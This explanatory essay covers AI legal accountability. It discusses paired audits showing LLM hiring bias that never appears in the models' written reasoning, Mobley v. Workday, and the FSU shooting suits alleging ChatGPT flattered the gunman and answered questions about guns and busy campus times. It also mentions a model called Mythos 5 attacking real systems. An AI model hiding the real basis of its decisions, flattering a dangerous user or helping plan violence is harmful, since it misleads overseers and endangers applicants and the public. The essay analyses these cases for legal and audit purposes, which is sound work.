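Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 applications to a model, each once under a typically White name and once under a typically Black name. These results are invented:

| Model's decision | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Invites both applicants | 400 |
| Rejects both | 500 |
| Invites only the White-named applicant | 70 |
| Invites only the Black-named applicant | 30 |

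The model invites 47% of the White-named applicants and 43% of the Black-named ones, a gap of four percentage points. If race made no difference, each of the 100 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A hundred tosses come out 70–30 or more lopsided, in either direction, about once in 13,000 attempts. The sampling error of the gap is:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

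Here b and c are the counts of the two kinds of split pair (70 and 30), and n is the number of pairs. The standard error is about one percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly two to six points. If the auditor had put White names on one set of 1,000 applications and Black names on a different set, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points, and the same gap could easily have been due to chance.

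Only the name differed within each pair, so the name must have caused the gap. The auditor can conclude this without a confession or knowledge of how the model works inside. If the model picks its words partly at random, a different decision within a single pair may be due to chance, but with the randomness switched off, even one such pair shows that the name changed that decision.

It is harder to show that the name mattered because of race. As *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out, a name rarely signals only one attribute and may also suggest class, age or religion. Models can also react to a name's spelling for no meaningful reason, so swapping one White name for another would probably split some pairs. Suppose such arbitrary reactions split 30 pairs in each direction. Then only 40 of the 70 decisions against Black-named applicants, or 57%, would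 reflect race or something associated with it. Auditors can narrow down the cause by using many names and signaling race in other ways.

The gap is also weak evidence about any one applicant. The model rejected 570 Black-named applicants and would have invited only 70 of them, about 12%, under the other name. But an investigator with access to the model could rerun a particular applicant's application with a different name, which is impossible with a recruiter who has already read it.

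### Realistic details that brought out bias

In simple paired tests, a short instruction not to discriminate had been enough to remove nearly all of the models' racial and gender bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) kept such instructions, using four versions, and added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its public careers page, and, in some tests, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

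Differences in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's gap, for example, grew from about 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta and they had to answer only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the researchers also told them to be highly selective. Wherever bias appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

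The bias stayed about the same size when the researchers removed every phrase like "from all backgrounds" from the text of Meta's careers page, so those phrases don't seem to be the cause. Models could also infer race from a college. When the researchers added membership of an alumni group to anonymous résumés, models favored applicants connected to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those connected to Georgetown or Emory.

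None of this showed in the models' written reasoning. The researchers searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender as a factor. They also found no acknowledgment in the 63 cases where Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on a résumé when the demographic signal changed. An investigator with only the transcripts would have seen reasonable-sounding judgments about skills and experience. The paired test detects the signal's effect whether the model was hiding its reasons or had no access to them.

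### What the internal edit added

Karvonen and Marks next tried to remove the bias from inside four open models. They averaged each model's activations on text associated with White people and on text associated with Black people, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction, a kind of scale on which any activation has a score. They did the same for gender. Then, as the model read an application, they moved every score to the midpoint between the two groups:

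edited activation = original activation − (score − midpoint) × direction

If the White average were 6 and the Black average 2, for instance, the edit would give every activation a score of 4, whatever name was on the application. The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. In settings where the models had not been biased, overall acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

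The paired test had already proved that the demographic signals changed decisions, and the edit helped explain how. Race is a more likely explanation for the effect of a Howard affiliation than the university's prestige or location, because the researchers had found their directions in separate artificial scenarios that had nothing to do with these colleges, and neutralizing those directions still removed most of the college effect. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a direction that separates racial groups on average may also carry information about class or anything else that goes with race in the training text.

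Karvonen and Marks could change the activations and count the decisions, which was also the kind of experiment missing in the PyPI case. They still didn't learn why the models preferred Black and female candidates, and they couldn't try the edit on the commercial models because outsiders can't access those models' activations.

### Newer models

Those models are now old. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran paired tests on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, invited only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or one in favor of Black-named applicants, up to 3.0 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the later models also favored women, while GPT-3.5-turbo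 favored men. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

The direction agrees with what Karvonen and Marks found, but Gao and colleagues did not repeat their experiment. They switched off reasoning and used a plain prompt, under which the 2025 models had also looked fair. GPT-5.4-mini's result therefore doesn't show how it would behave with a careers page and a demand for the top 10%. The claim that bias reversed between generations also depends on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training caused the change, but their data can't confirm this.

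Other audits differ on the direction of bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment by An and colleagues in which several models scored women higher but Black men lower than similarly qualified applicants. It also cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, in which ties and a preference for one position in the order had effects comparable in size to the demographic ones. If a model tends to choose whichever candidate comes first, an auditor who always lists the White-named candidate first will mistake that tendency for racial bias. Running each comparison in both orders solves that problem, but the differences among audits are still a reason not to apply results from one setup to another.

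### Different treatment and unequal results

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It allows claims of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and plaintiffs usually have to prove a discriminatory motive. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without enough justification. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company had required a high school diploma or a passing test score for jobs that didn't call for them. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent.

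In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained how to find out whether a trait caused a decision: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." The paired test does nearly this, so it suits claims of disparate treatment. It is less useful for disparate impact, which concerns what happens to real applicants. A model that marks people down for career breaks might treat "Emily" and "Greg" identically on every matched résumé and still reject far more women, because women take more career breaks.

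People can sue for disparate treatment whichever group the bias favors. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects members of majority groups on the same terms as everyone else. If one of these models rejected a White man because of his race, he would have the same claim as a Black woman rejected because of hers.

### Whose intent

A model can respond to race without intending anything about it. It might favor Black applicants to balance the workforce, which would be an aim as Ward and colleagues define it. Or it might be repeating an association from its training, or overcorrecting because its instructions warned it about discrimination. Following their definition, a researcher could test for this aim by telling the model that the shortlist already matches the mix of applicants. If the preference then disappears, balance was probably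 the aim, although the model might instead have read the new sentence as a hint to ignore race. If the preference persists, habit becomes more likely.

A court wouldn't have to settle this. Title VII regulates employers and those who act for them, so the court would look for a motive in people. It could ask what the employer knew when it bought the system and what it did after learning of a disparity. Knowledge alone may not be enough to show a motive. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court said that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

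But an employer can commit disparate treatment without ill will. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a utility required women to pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The Court found a violation, since the rule treated each woman differently because of her sex. A plaintiff could argue that a model whose decisions depend on race is a rule of this kind. The employer would answer that the utility wrote its rule and knew what was in it, while nobody wrote a rule about race into the model. That answer is reasonable until someone shows the employer a paired test in which changing the applicant's race changes the decision. If the employer keeps using the model after that, it knows that race is affecting its decisions, and its position is much closer to the utility's.

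### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case about hiring software has gone differently so far. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and received no offers. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights, the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and let his disparate impact claims proceed. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court would not treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

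In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged forty and over to join the case as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, HR Dive reports, Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law go ahead, along with one plaintiff's claim that the software screened her out because of her asthma and history of cancer. The next month, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

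On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

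The comparison between employers is much weaker than a paired test. Most applications fail whether or not the employer uses the feature. If employers without it rejected 96% of these applicants and employers with it rejected 98%, the feature might have halved the applicants' chances, but they would still report being rejected almost every time. The two groups of employers may also differ in the jobs they offer. The audits of language models provide little evidence about Workday, whose features are different systems.

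Workday has tested its own tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe a May 2026 order in which the court treated the data as confidential between lawyer and client because Workday's attorneys had selected it to give legal advice. The court also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records because it found that Workday didn't control them. But it ordered Workday to produce documents on the makeup of its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools itself, so those documents might show what it knew about disparities.

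### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, it told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they imposed liability for unequal results without regard to likely intent. The office accepts disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

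The opinion is the administration's reading of the law, and courts don't have to follow it. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves Title VII, private lawsuits and state-law claims unchanged. Mobley's lawsuit is private, and its age claims come under a separate statute. In practice, applicants can expect less help from the EEOC, which had supported Mobley earlier in the case.

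If courts did adopt the opinion's approach, paired tests would become more valuable. Plaintiffs would have to show that a specific practice caused the disparity and that the remaining disparity suggests intent. A test that changes only the sign of an applicant's race rules out most innocent explanations, though for a model it doesn't show what any human intended. Plaintiffs would also have to identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well with less disparity. An edited model like those of Karvonen and Marks is an obvious candidate. But they measured its general knowledge and acceptance rates, not whether it still picked good employees, which a court would want to know.

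### Questioning an algorithm

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan (of the résumé study) and others, argued that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. A recruiter can hide a prejudice or be unaware of it, and nobody can check the answer to "Would you have hired her if she were White?" With an algorithm, investigators can change the input and see whether the output changes. They can also examine the choices people made in building it, such as what outcome it should predict and which examples it should learn from. For instance, a company that trains a model to predict managers' ratings may build in those managers' prejudices, and its records would show that it chose ratings over sales figures. The paper added that the law must make companies keep such records and let investigators use them.

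The audits show that the argument about inputs has held up well. The argument about choices fits language models less well, because no one assembled their training text for hiring. The developer chose the text, a vendor may have built the product, and the employer may have written the prompt that brought out the bias.

The condition about records has also become more demanding. Karvonen and Marks reached opposite verdicts on the same models by adding a careers page to the prompt, so an investigator needs the exact prompt and settings as well as the exact version of the model. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini leaned slightly the opposite way from GPT-3.5-turbo, so testing it would give the wrong answer to a plaintiff rejected by GPT-3.5-turbo. Workday says that each customer switches on and configures its features separately, and the proposed classes cover six years of applications.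 An investigator might therefore audit the current software faultlessly and still learn very little about why it scored someone badly several years ago.

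## The Florida State University shooting and criminal intent

A court can decide whether an employer discriminated without deciding what its hiring software intended, but murder is harder to separate from intent. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men and wounded at least five other people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. The accused, a student, Phoenix Ikner, had been using ChatGPT for more than a year. In April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

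### What ChatGPT allegedly told the gunman

Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was among those killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. She alleges that Ikner told ChatGPT he was lonely, depressed and bullied, and that he discussed Nazism, terrorism and earlier school shootings with it. ChatGPT flattered him, helped with his homework and advised him to see a therapist. He asked about suicide many times, but it gave him a suicide hotline only twice.

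Four of the alleged exchanges matter most for a criminal case.

| What Ikner asked | What ChatGPT answered | Does the question reveal a plan by itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What guns and ammunition were in his photos, and how they worked | Identified them and explained how to use them | No, new gun owners ask this |
| How many victims a school shooting needs to make national news | Gave rough numbers and other factors | It is alarming, but a student of the media might ask |
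| When the FSU student union is busiest | Weekday lunchtimes, from 11:30 to 1:30 | No |
| What would happen after a shooting at FSU, and to the shooter | Described the national reaction, then the trial and prison | It is alarming, but a frightened student might ask |

According to Joshi, the last of these exchanges took place on the day of the attack, and Ikner also used ChatGPT in his parked car to learn how to load and operate a shotgun. He started shooting at about 11:57. The shotgun failed, so he used a handgun.

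No court has tested these allegations, and they draw on a small selection of the messages. Orlando Weekly reports that journalists at the Florida Phoenix reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, from March 2024 until minutes before the shooting. A dozen alarming exchanges are much easier to notice in a complaint than among thousands of messages about workouts and haircuts, especially for a reader who already knows about the shooting.

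Joshi describes ChatGPT in two ways that are hard to reconcile. She alleges that its discussions with Ikner amounted to "co-conspiring", which would require it to have understood the plan. She also alleges that the conversations would have alerted "any thinking human", but that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots". Lawyers may plead alternatives, and ChatGPT's failure to understand is enough for a claim that OpenAI was careless or its product defective. But a murder prosecutor who relied on ChatGPT's own state of mind would have to prove that it understood the plan.

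### The investigation and the lawsuits

Uthmeier accepts that ChatGPT is not a person and can't be a defendant. At the April press conference, he spoke instead about the company, and FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* reports him saying there was "nothing new about corporations being held liable for criminal conduct". He is right, since the US Supreme Court upheld a railroad company's conviction in 1909 and Florida prosecutors have even charged a company with murder. In 1999 they brought 110 counts of third-degree murder against SabreTech, a maintenance firm whose workers had mishandled oxygen generators that started a fire on a ValuJet airliner. The company later pleaded no contest to a single hazardous-waste charge, and the state dropped the rest. Third-degree murder in Florida doesn't require an intent to kill, so even that case would have been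 easier to prove than one based on deliberate help.

*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists the records that the Florida Attorney General's Office subpoenaed from OpenAI. The office asked for the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten themselves or others, its policies on cooperating with police, charts showing who was in charge on three dates, and a list of the employees working on ChatGPT. These records could show what people at OpenAI knew and decided. The subpoena list doesn't include a copy of the model that answered Ikner, which investigators would need to rerun the conversations. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since April 2025, so a copy may be hard to get later.

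The criminal investigation was still open in September, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, and no charge against OpenAI had become public by early December. Uthmeier has proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose AI products contribute to crimes. Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that nobody had drafted it yet and that Uthmeier was still asking about OpenAI's executives, "What intentionality was there?" The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so any charge over the FSU shooting has to meet the requirements that Florida law already had in 2025.

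The state has also filed a civil suit accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers. A federal judge returned the suit to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Later that month, Uthmeier made another filing seeking to prevent OpenAI's development work, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. This consumer-protection case depends on what the company told customers, so the state could win it without proving anything about the shooting.

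Another private plaintiff, Reese Gourley, survived the attack and sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argues that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company has denied responsibility from the start and, according to Fortune (2026), says it volunteered information to the police.

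OpenAI can answer a charge of deliberate help by claiming only that nobody at the company knew of the plan, because nobody there could then have meant to assist it. The claim that it "could not have known" is stronger and harder to defend, since the messages were on OpenAI's servers and the company could have had software look for this combination of questions. Whether it should have done so is a question of negligence, which is a different accusation from murder.

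Joshi also argues that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI, Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The closest precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after one had followed it. But the publisher had agreed, for the purposes of the free-speech argument, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has made no such concession, so intent would come up even in deciding whether free speech protects it.

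### If a person had given the same answers

In Florida, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that someone then commits or attempts can be as guilty as the person who carried it out. Uthmeier bases his comparison on this rule. The state's standard jury instructions also require that the helper had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and meant to assist or encourage it.

If a clerk at a university information desk had known Ikner for a year and had given him all of ChatGPT's answers, prosecutors could easily prove that the clerk had done something to help, since words are enough. They wouldn't have to show that the attack depended on the clerk's answers. In *State v. Tally* (1894), a classic Alabama case, the court held that aid counts even if it only makes the crime easier. So the clerk would have a weak defense in arguing that an FSU student must already have known that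 the student union fills up at lunchtime.

It is less clear whether the clerk knew what Ikner was planning, because very few people who ask alarming questions go on to kill anyone. Suppose that one person in ten million is planning a shooting, and that he has an 80% chance of asking about school shootings, media coverage and the busiest time on campus. If 100 of the others ask the same things out of curiosity or fear, the chance that any one person who asks is planning a shooting is 0.8 ÷ 100.8, or about 0.8%. If the person also shows the clerk photos of guns, and then asks how to load one on the same day he asks about a shooting at his own university, perhaps only one innocent person in the ten million would match him, and the chance rises to 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 44%.

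These figures are invented, but they show why the last day matters so much. A clerk who realized that the chance was near 44% and kept answering would clearly be reckless. Whether the clerk also acted knowingly would still be arguable under the Model Penal Code's "high probability" test.

The clerk's best defense would be that they didn't act with the purpose of helping the crime. Under the Model Penal Code, killing someone knowingly is murder, just as killing them purposely is, so a man who blows up a plane to collect insurance on its cargo can't defend himself by calling the passengers' deaths a side effect. Convicting a helper usually requires more than knowledge. Section 2.06 of the Code requires "the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the crime, and the American Law Institute adopted that wording after rejecting a draft under which knowing help could have been enough.

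Courts have not been entirely consistent about whether knowingly helping with a crime is enough to show intent. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone who actively joins in a federal crime with full advance knowledge of it intends the crime. It expressly left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells a gun knowing, but not caring, how the buyer will use it. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California court refused to infer that the owner of a telephone answering service had joined a conspiracy just because he knew some customers were prostitutes, but suggested that knowledge might be enough if the crime were serious.

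The clerk is in much the same position as the gun-shop owner. A jury might infer a shared purpose from a year of friendly talk, but most of that talk was about other things, and the clerk would have given anybody the same answer about lunchtimes. Uthmeier's prediction of a murder charge may be right, since prosecutors often bring charges they can't be sure of proving, but a conviction would be much less certain, even for a human defendant.

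### What changes when the speaker is a model

The act requirement is the easiest to deal with. The Code's "bodily movement" excludes a language model, but Ikner still received ChatGPT's answers, and if they helped him, it did not matter who wrote them. A court could treat the answers as something OpenAI supplied, as it would a printed manual. It would then still have to look for the guilty mind in the company.

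Knowledge is a bigger problem, because it isn't obvious what information ChatGPT had available. Normally it would have had the current conversation, its instructions and whatever the memory software added from earlier chats. Joshi points out that ChatGPT remembered Ikner's recent conversion to Christianity, so it had some access to earlier chats. OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's earlier conversations one week before the shooting. Investigators would need to know whether Ikner had that feature and what it retrieved.

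If the question about lunchtimes arrived in a new chat with no reminder of the others, the fair comparison is a call center where each call goes to a different operator, not a clerk who had known Ikner for a year. The operator who explained the gun and the one who answered the question about lunchtimes might both be innocent, although anyone who had heard both calls would have been alarmed. "Any thinking human" would have made the connection only if they had seen all the chats.

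If investigators had the preserved model and the exact text it received, they could stop the transcript at the question about lunchtimes and ask the model what the user might be planning. As with Mythos 5, a good answer would show that the model could detect the danger, but not that it had done so before anyone asked.

A better experiment would replace Ikner's messages about shootings with messages about a charity bake sale, then repeat the question about the busiest time. Someone who intends to help a killer should help differently from someone helping a baker, for example by volunteering where people gather and how they might leave. If ChatGPT gave the same answer both times, that would be evidence against a shared purpose, but it would not show whether the model had missed the danger or had noticed it and carried on. Investigators could then have the user state his plan openly. If ChatGPT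 refused, its earlier help would look more like a failure to notice than indifference, although the refusal might only reflect a rule about explicit threats.

Intent is the element most clearly missing. ChatGPT's answers suggest that it was trying to respond to the user, and nothing in the published exchanges suggests that the conversation would have failed at its aim if nobody had died. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, the deaths would therefore be at most a side effect. Behavior alone can't exclude a hidden wish to cause them, but ordinary helpfulness explains the same answers without one. Joshi's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions doesn't change this much, because a system trained to agree with people will encourage a violent man without intending violence.

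### Five proposals for a defendant without a guilty mind

Legal scholars have been preparing for a case like this, and they disagree about what should replace the missing intent. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee argues that the law's usual tests fail for opaque models. Courts normally examine an actor's reasons, but a neural network may have none that a person can read, and its designers may not be able to predict what it will do. For instance, a trading program told only to make money might learn to manipulate a market without anyone intending it. Nobody is liable if courts insist on intent, but dropping the requirement altogether may discourage useful systems, especially those of small companies.

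Bathaee therefore proposes a sliding scale, in which courts would apply the usual tests of intent and causation when people closely supervise a transparent system, and relax them when people let an opaque system act alone. In the FSU case, a plaintiff would need evidence of how closely OpenAI monitored conversations and how well it could explain ChatGPT's answers. Reruns can help with the second point by showing which parts of a conversation affected a reply, but evidence of monitoring has to come from company records.

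Opacity isn't the main obstacle in this case, though. Suppose researchers could read every step of ChatGPT's computation and found that it had never represented Ikner as dangerous. The model would be transparent, but there would still be no one other than the shooter who intended the murders. Bathaee's proposal works best when a guilty aim might be hidden somewhere, and there may not have been one behind ChatGPT's responses.

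In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards, such as whether their behavior was reasonable, instead of looking for intentions in them. The people and companies who design, train and use the programs would be responsible. The law already treats people similarly when it holds them to the standard of a reasonable person, whatever they were thinking, or presumes that they intended the foreseeable results of their acts.

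Behavioral evidence is most useful for this theory. A court could ask how often ChatGPT gave dangerous help in conversations like Ikner's, how other chatbots responded to the same messages, and what a better safeguard would have cost. Investigators can answer the first two questions by running the systems. "Any thinking human" is already close to an objective standard, so Joshi could make her argument in these terms without mentioning a conspiracy. But an objective standard doesn't easily support a murder conviction, which is a disadvantage for Uthmeier. Ayres and Balkin are mostly concerned with civil wrongs such as defamation and copyright infringement, where the remedy is money. Presuming that OpenAI intended whatever was foreseeable would mean presuming the intent needed for murder, and the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge can't tell jurors to presume criminal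 intent in this way.

Gervais and Nay (2026) would treat some AI conduct as intentional under particular doctrines. A court could then accept that an AI agent meant to make an offer, for example, without deciding whether it could mean to commit a crime. This seems sensible, because the law uses "intent" for several purposes. Contract law uses it mostly to protect people who rely on what others appear to mean, which behavior can show, while murder law uses it to identify the worst killers, which takes more than the appearance of intent.

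Applying their approach to the Florida case would require a test suited to complicity. The most natural test is whether the model adapted its help to a criminal purpose that its text revealed, which is what the bake-sale experiment measures. If ChatGPT had offered a known killer better ways to find victims, that could be called intentional help. A lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably worry that jurors who hear that a chatbot "intentionally" helped a gunman might think of malice, even if the judge has defined the term more narrowly.

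Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use observable goal-directedness as a proxy for intent and trace it back to human actors. Researchers can test for goal-directedness by putting obstacles in a system's way and seeing whether it finds another route to the same result. Mythos 5 did this repeatedly when it attacked real systems. ChatGPT showed much less goal-directedness in its exchanges with Ikner, where it answered questions and waited for more. Joshi does allege that ChatGPT had one persistent aim, to keep users talking. She says OpenAI designed it to accept Ikner's view of things and ask him follow-up questions.

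Reruns could confirm that ChatGPT tried to prolong conversations, even with users who seemed dangerous, but they couldn't show who, if anyone, had wanted that. A model may learn to prolong conversations because a manager asked for it, or because the people who rated its answers happened to like friendly ones. Investigators would need training records, emails and testimony to connect the model's goal to a person's. If they found that a manager had put engagement first, that would show the manager wanted customers, not that they wanted anyone to die. It could still be strong evidence that the company disregarded a risk.

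In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Sarch consider the most radical option, convicting the AI itself. They think the idea is more coherent than it sounds. The law already punishes corporations, which have no minds of their own, and a machine could count as having a purpose if it steered its conduct toward an outcome and adjusted when circumstances changed. Punishment might also express society's condemnation and give developers a reason to be careful. But they conclude that the drawbacks would probably outweigh these benefits, and they favor modest changes to people's criminal and civil liability instead.

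On Abbott and Sarch's account of purpose, behavior could in principle show that an AI system acted with purpose, but the behavior in the FSU record doesn't. The state has also charged a human, Ikner, whereas punishing a machine is tempting when a crime has no human criminal. Switching off a model that OpenAI has already replaced wouldn't deter anyone. Whether the model could deserve punishment depends on whether it is a moral agent, which Abbott and Sarch's functional test for purpose doesn't settle.

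### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court has already had to decide whose state of mind counts when ChatGPT causes harm. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. The summary included an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found out that this was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

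OpenAI won in May 2025, before trial. Because Walters was a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The court looked for actual malice in OpenAI and its employees, and found no evidence that anyone there had known what ChatGPT would write about Walters. It also rejected his argument that OpenAI was at fault because it knew ChatGPT sometimes invented things. The company had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them.

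Because the law required knowledge in a defendant and ChatGPT wasn't a defendant, nobody had to find out whether it "knew" that the accusation was false. Investigators might have learned something about that by asking fresh copies of the model who Walters was, or by checking whether it described the lawsuit correctly when it had the full text, but the results wouldn't have helped Walters.

The decision comes from a trial court and doesn't bind judges in Florida. It also rested on other grounds, including that Riehl hadn't taken the statement as fact and that Walters had suffered no loss. Still, OpenAI can make a similar argument about the shooting. Its staff knew some users might be violent, just as they knew some answers would be false, but that doesn't mean they knew about Ikner.

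That argument works against a charge of deliberately helping him, but less well against a charge of recklessness. Actual malice concerns one particular statement, so general knowledge of errors doesn't prove it. But someone who fires a gun into a crowd is reckless even if he knows nothing about the person he hits. If prosecutors found that OpenAI's managers had understood that ChatGPT was likely to help people plan killings, and had released it without reasonable safeguards, the managers could not defend themselves by saying they had never heard of Ikner. Prosecutors would also have to persuade a court that the managers' decision caused the deaths, even though the gunman later made his own decision to shoot. *Walters* would help OpenAI on the facts, because the court there was impressed by the company's efforts to fix a known problem.

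### Combining what different employees knew

Large companies divide up their work, so no single employee may have known enough to be guilty. One engineer at OpenAI might have known that the safety filters checked messages one at a time. A researcher might have known that people planning violence reveal it gradually, and a manager might have known that nobody was reviewing long conversations. Together, these facts would amount to evidence of a serious danger that none of the three had recognized.

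Some courts have allowed prosecutors to add such pieces together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly used several checks at once to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The bank argued that no single employee both knew about them and understood the duty to report them. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by keeping its staff ignorant of one another's work.

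The doctrine has limits, because adding facts together doesn't create an intention. If one employee knows that a door is unlocked and another knows that a thief is nearby, the company may know both facts, but it hasn't decided to help the thief. In the bank's case, the jury also needed evidence that the bank had acted willfully, and the court found enough in the bank's indifference to its obligations. Later courts have been more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty knowledge under the False Claims Act by combining what innocent employees each knew.

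The closest case to a death caused by a chatbot may be *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010). A nursing home resident in Massachusetts died after her wheelchair went down the front steps. She was supposed to wear a device that would have set off an alarm, but staff had mistakenly removed the order from her records. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter and wanted to combine the failings of several employees, none of whom had been reckless individually. The state's highest court held that the company could be guilty only if at least one employee was.

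If Florida's courts took the same view, prosecutors would have to find one person at OpenAI with the guilty state of mind, which may be why they asked for the organizational charts. A moderator who had read Ikner's messages and ignored them would change the case completely, but no public account mentions one. Executives who had avoided monitoring so as not to learn what it would reveal might also be culpable under the rule about wilful blindness. ChatGPT's behavior can't establish that either of these things happened.

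Prosecutors might try to count the model as another employee and combine what it could infer about Ikner with what the staff knew about the safeguards. The usual rule covers people who work for a company, and it isn't clear why a court should extend it to software. A company doesn't know everything stored on its computers. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper could have discovered errors in an advertisement by checking articles in its own files. The Supreme Court held that the files didn't prove the newspaper knew of the errors, because knowledge had to be "brought home to the persons" responsible for publishing the advertisement. Ikner's messages were in OpenAI's files much as those articles were in the newspaper's.

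A language model does more than store text, so the comparison with a filing cabinet is less favorable to OpenAI. If reruns showed that ChatGPT reliably identified Ikner's plan whenever someone asked it to, OpenAI could have used the model already running in the conversation to detect the plan. That would be good evidence that the company could have prevented ChatGPT from helping him with little effort, and it would support a claim of negligence far better than a charge of murder.

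## The 2026 testing incidents and human negligence

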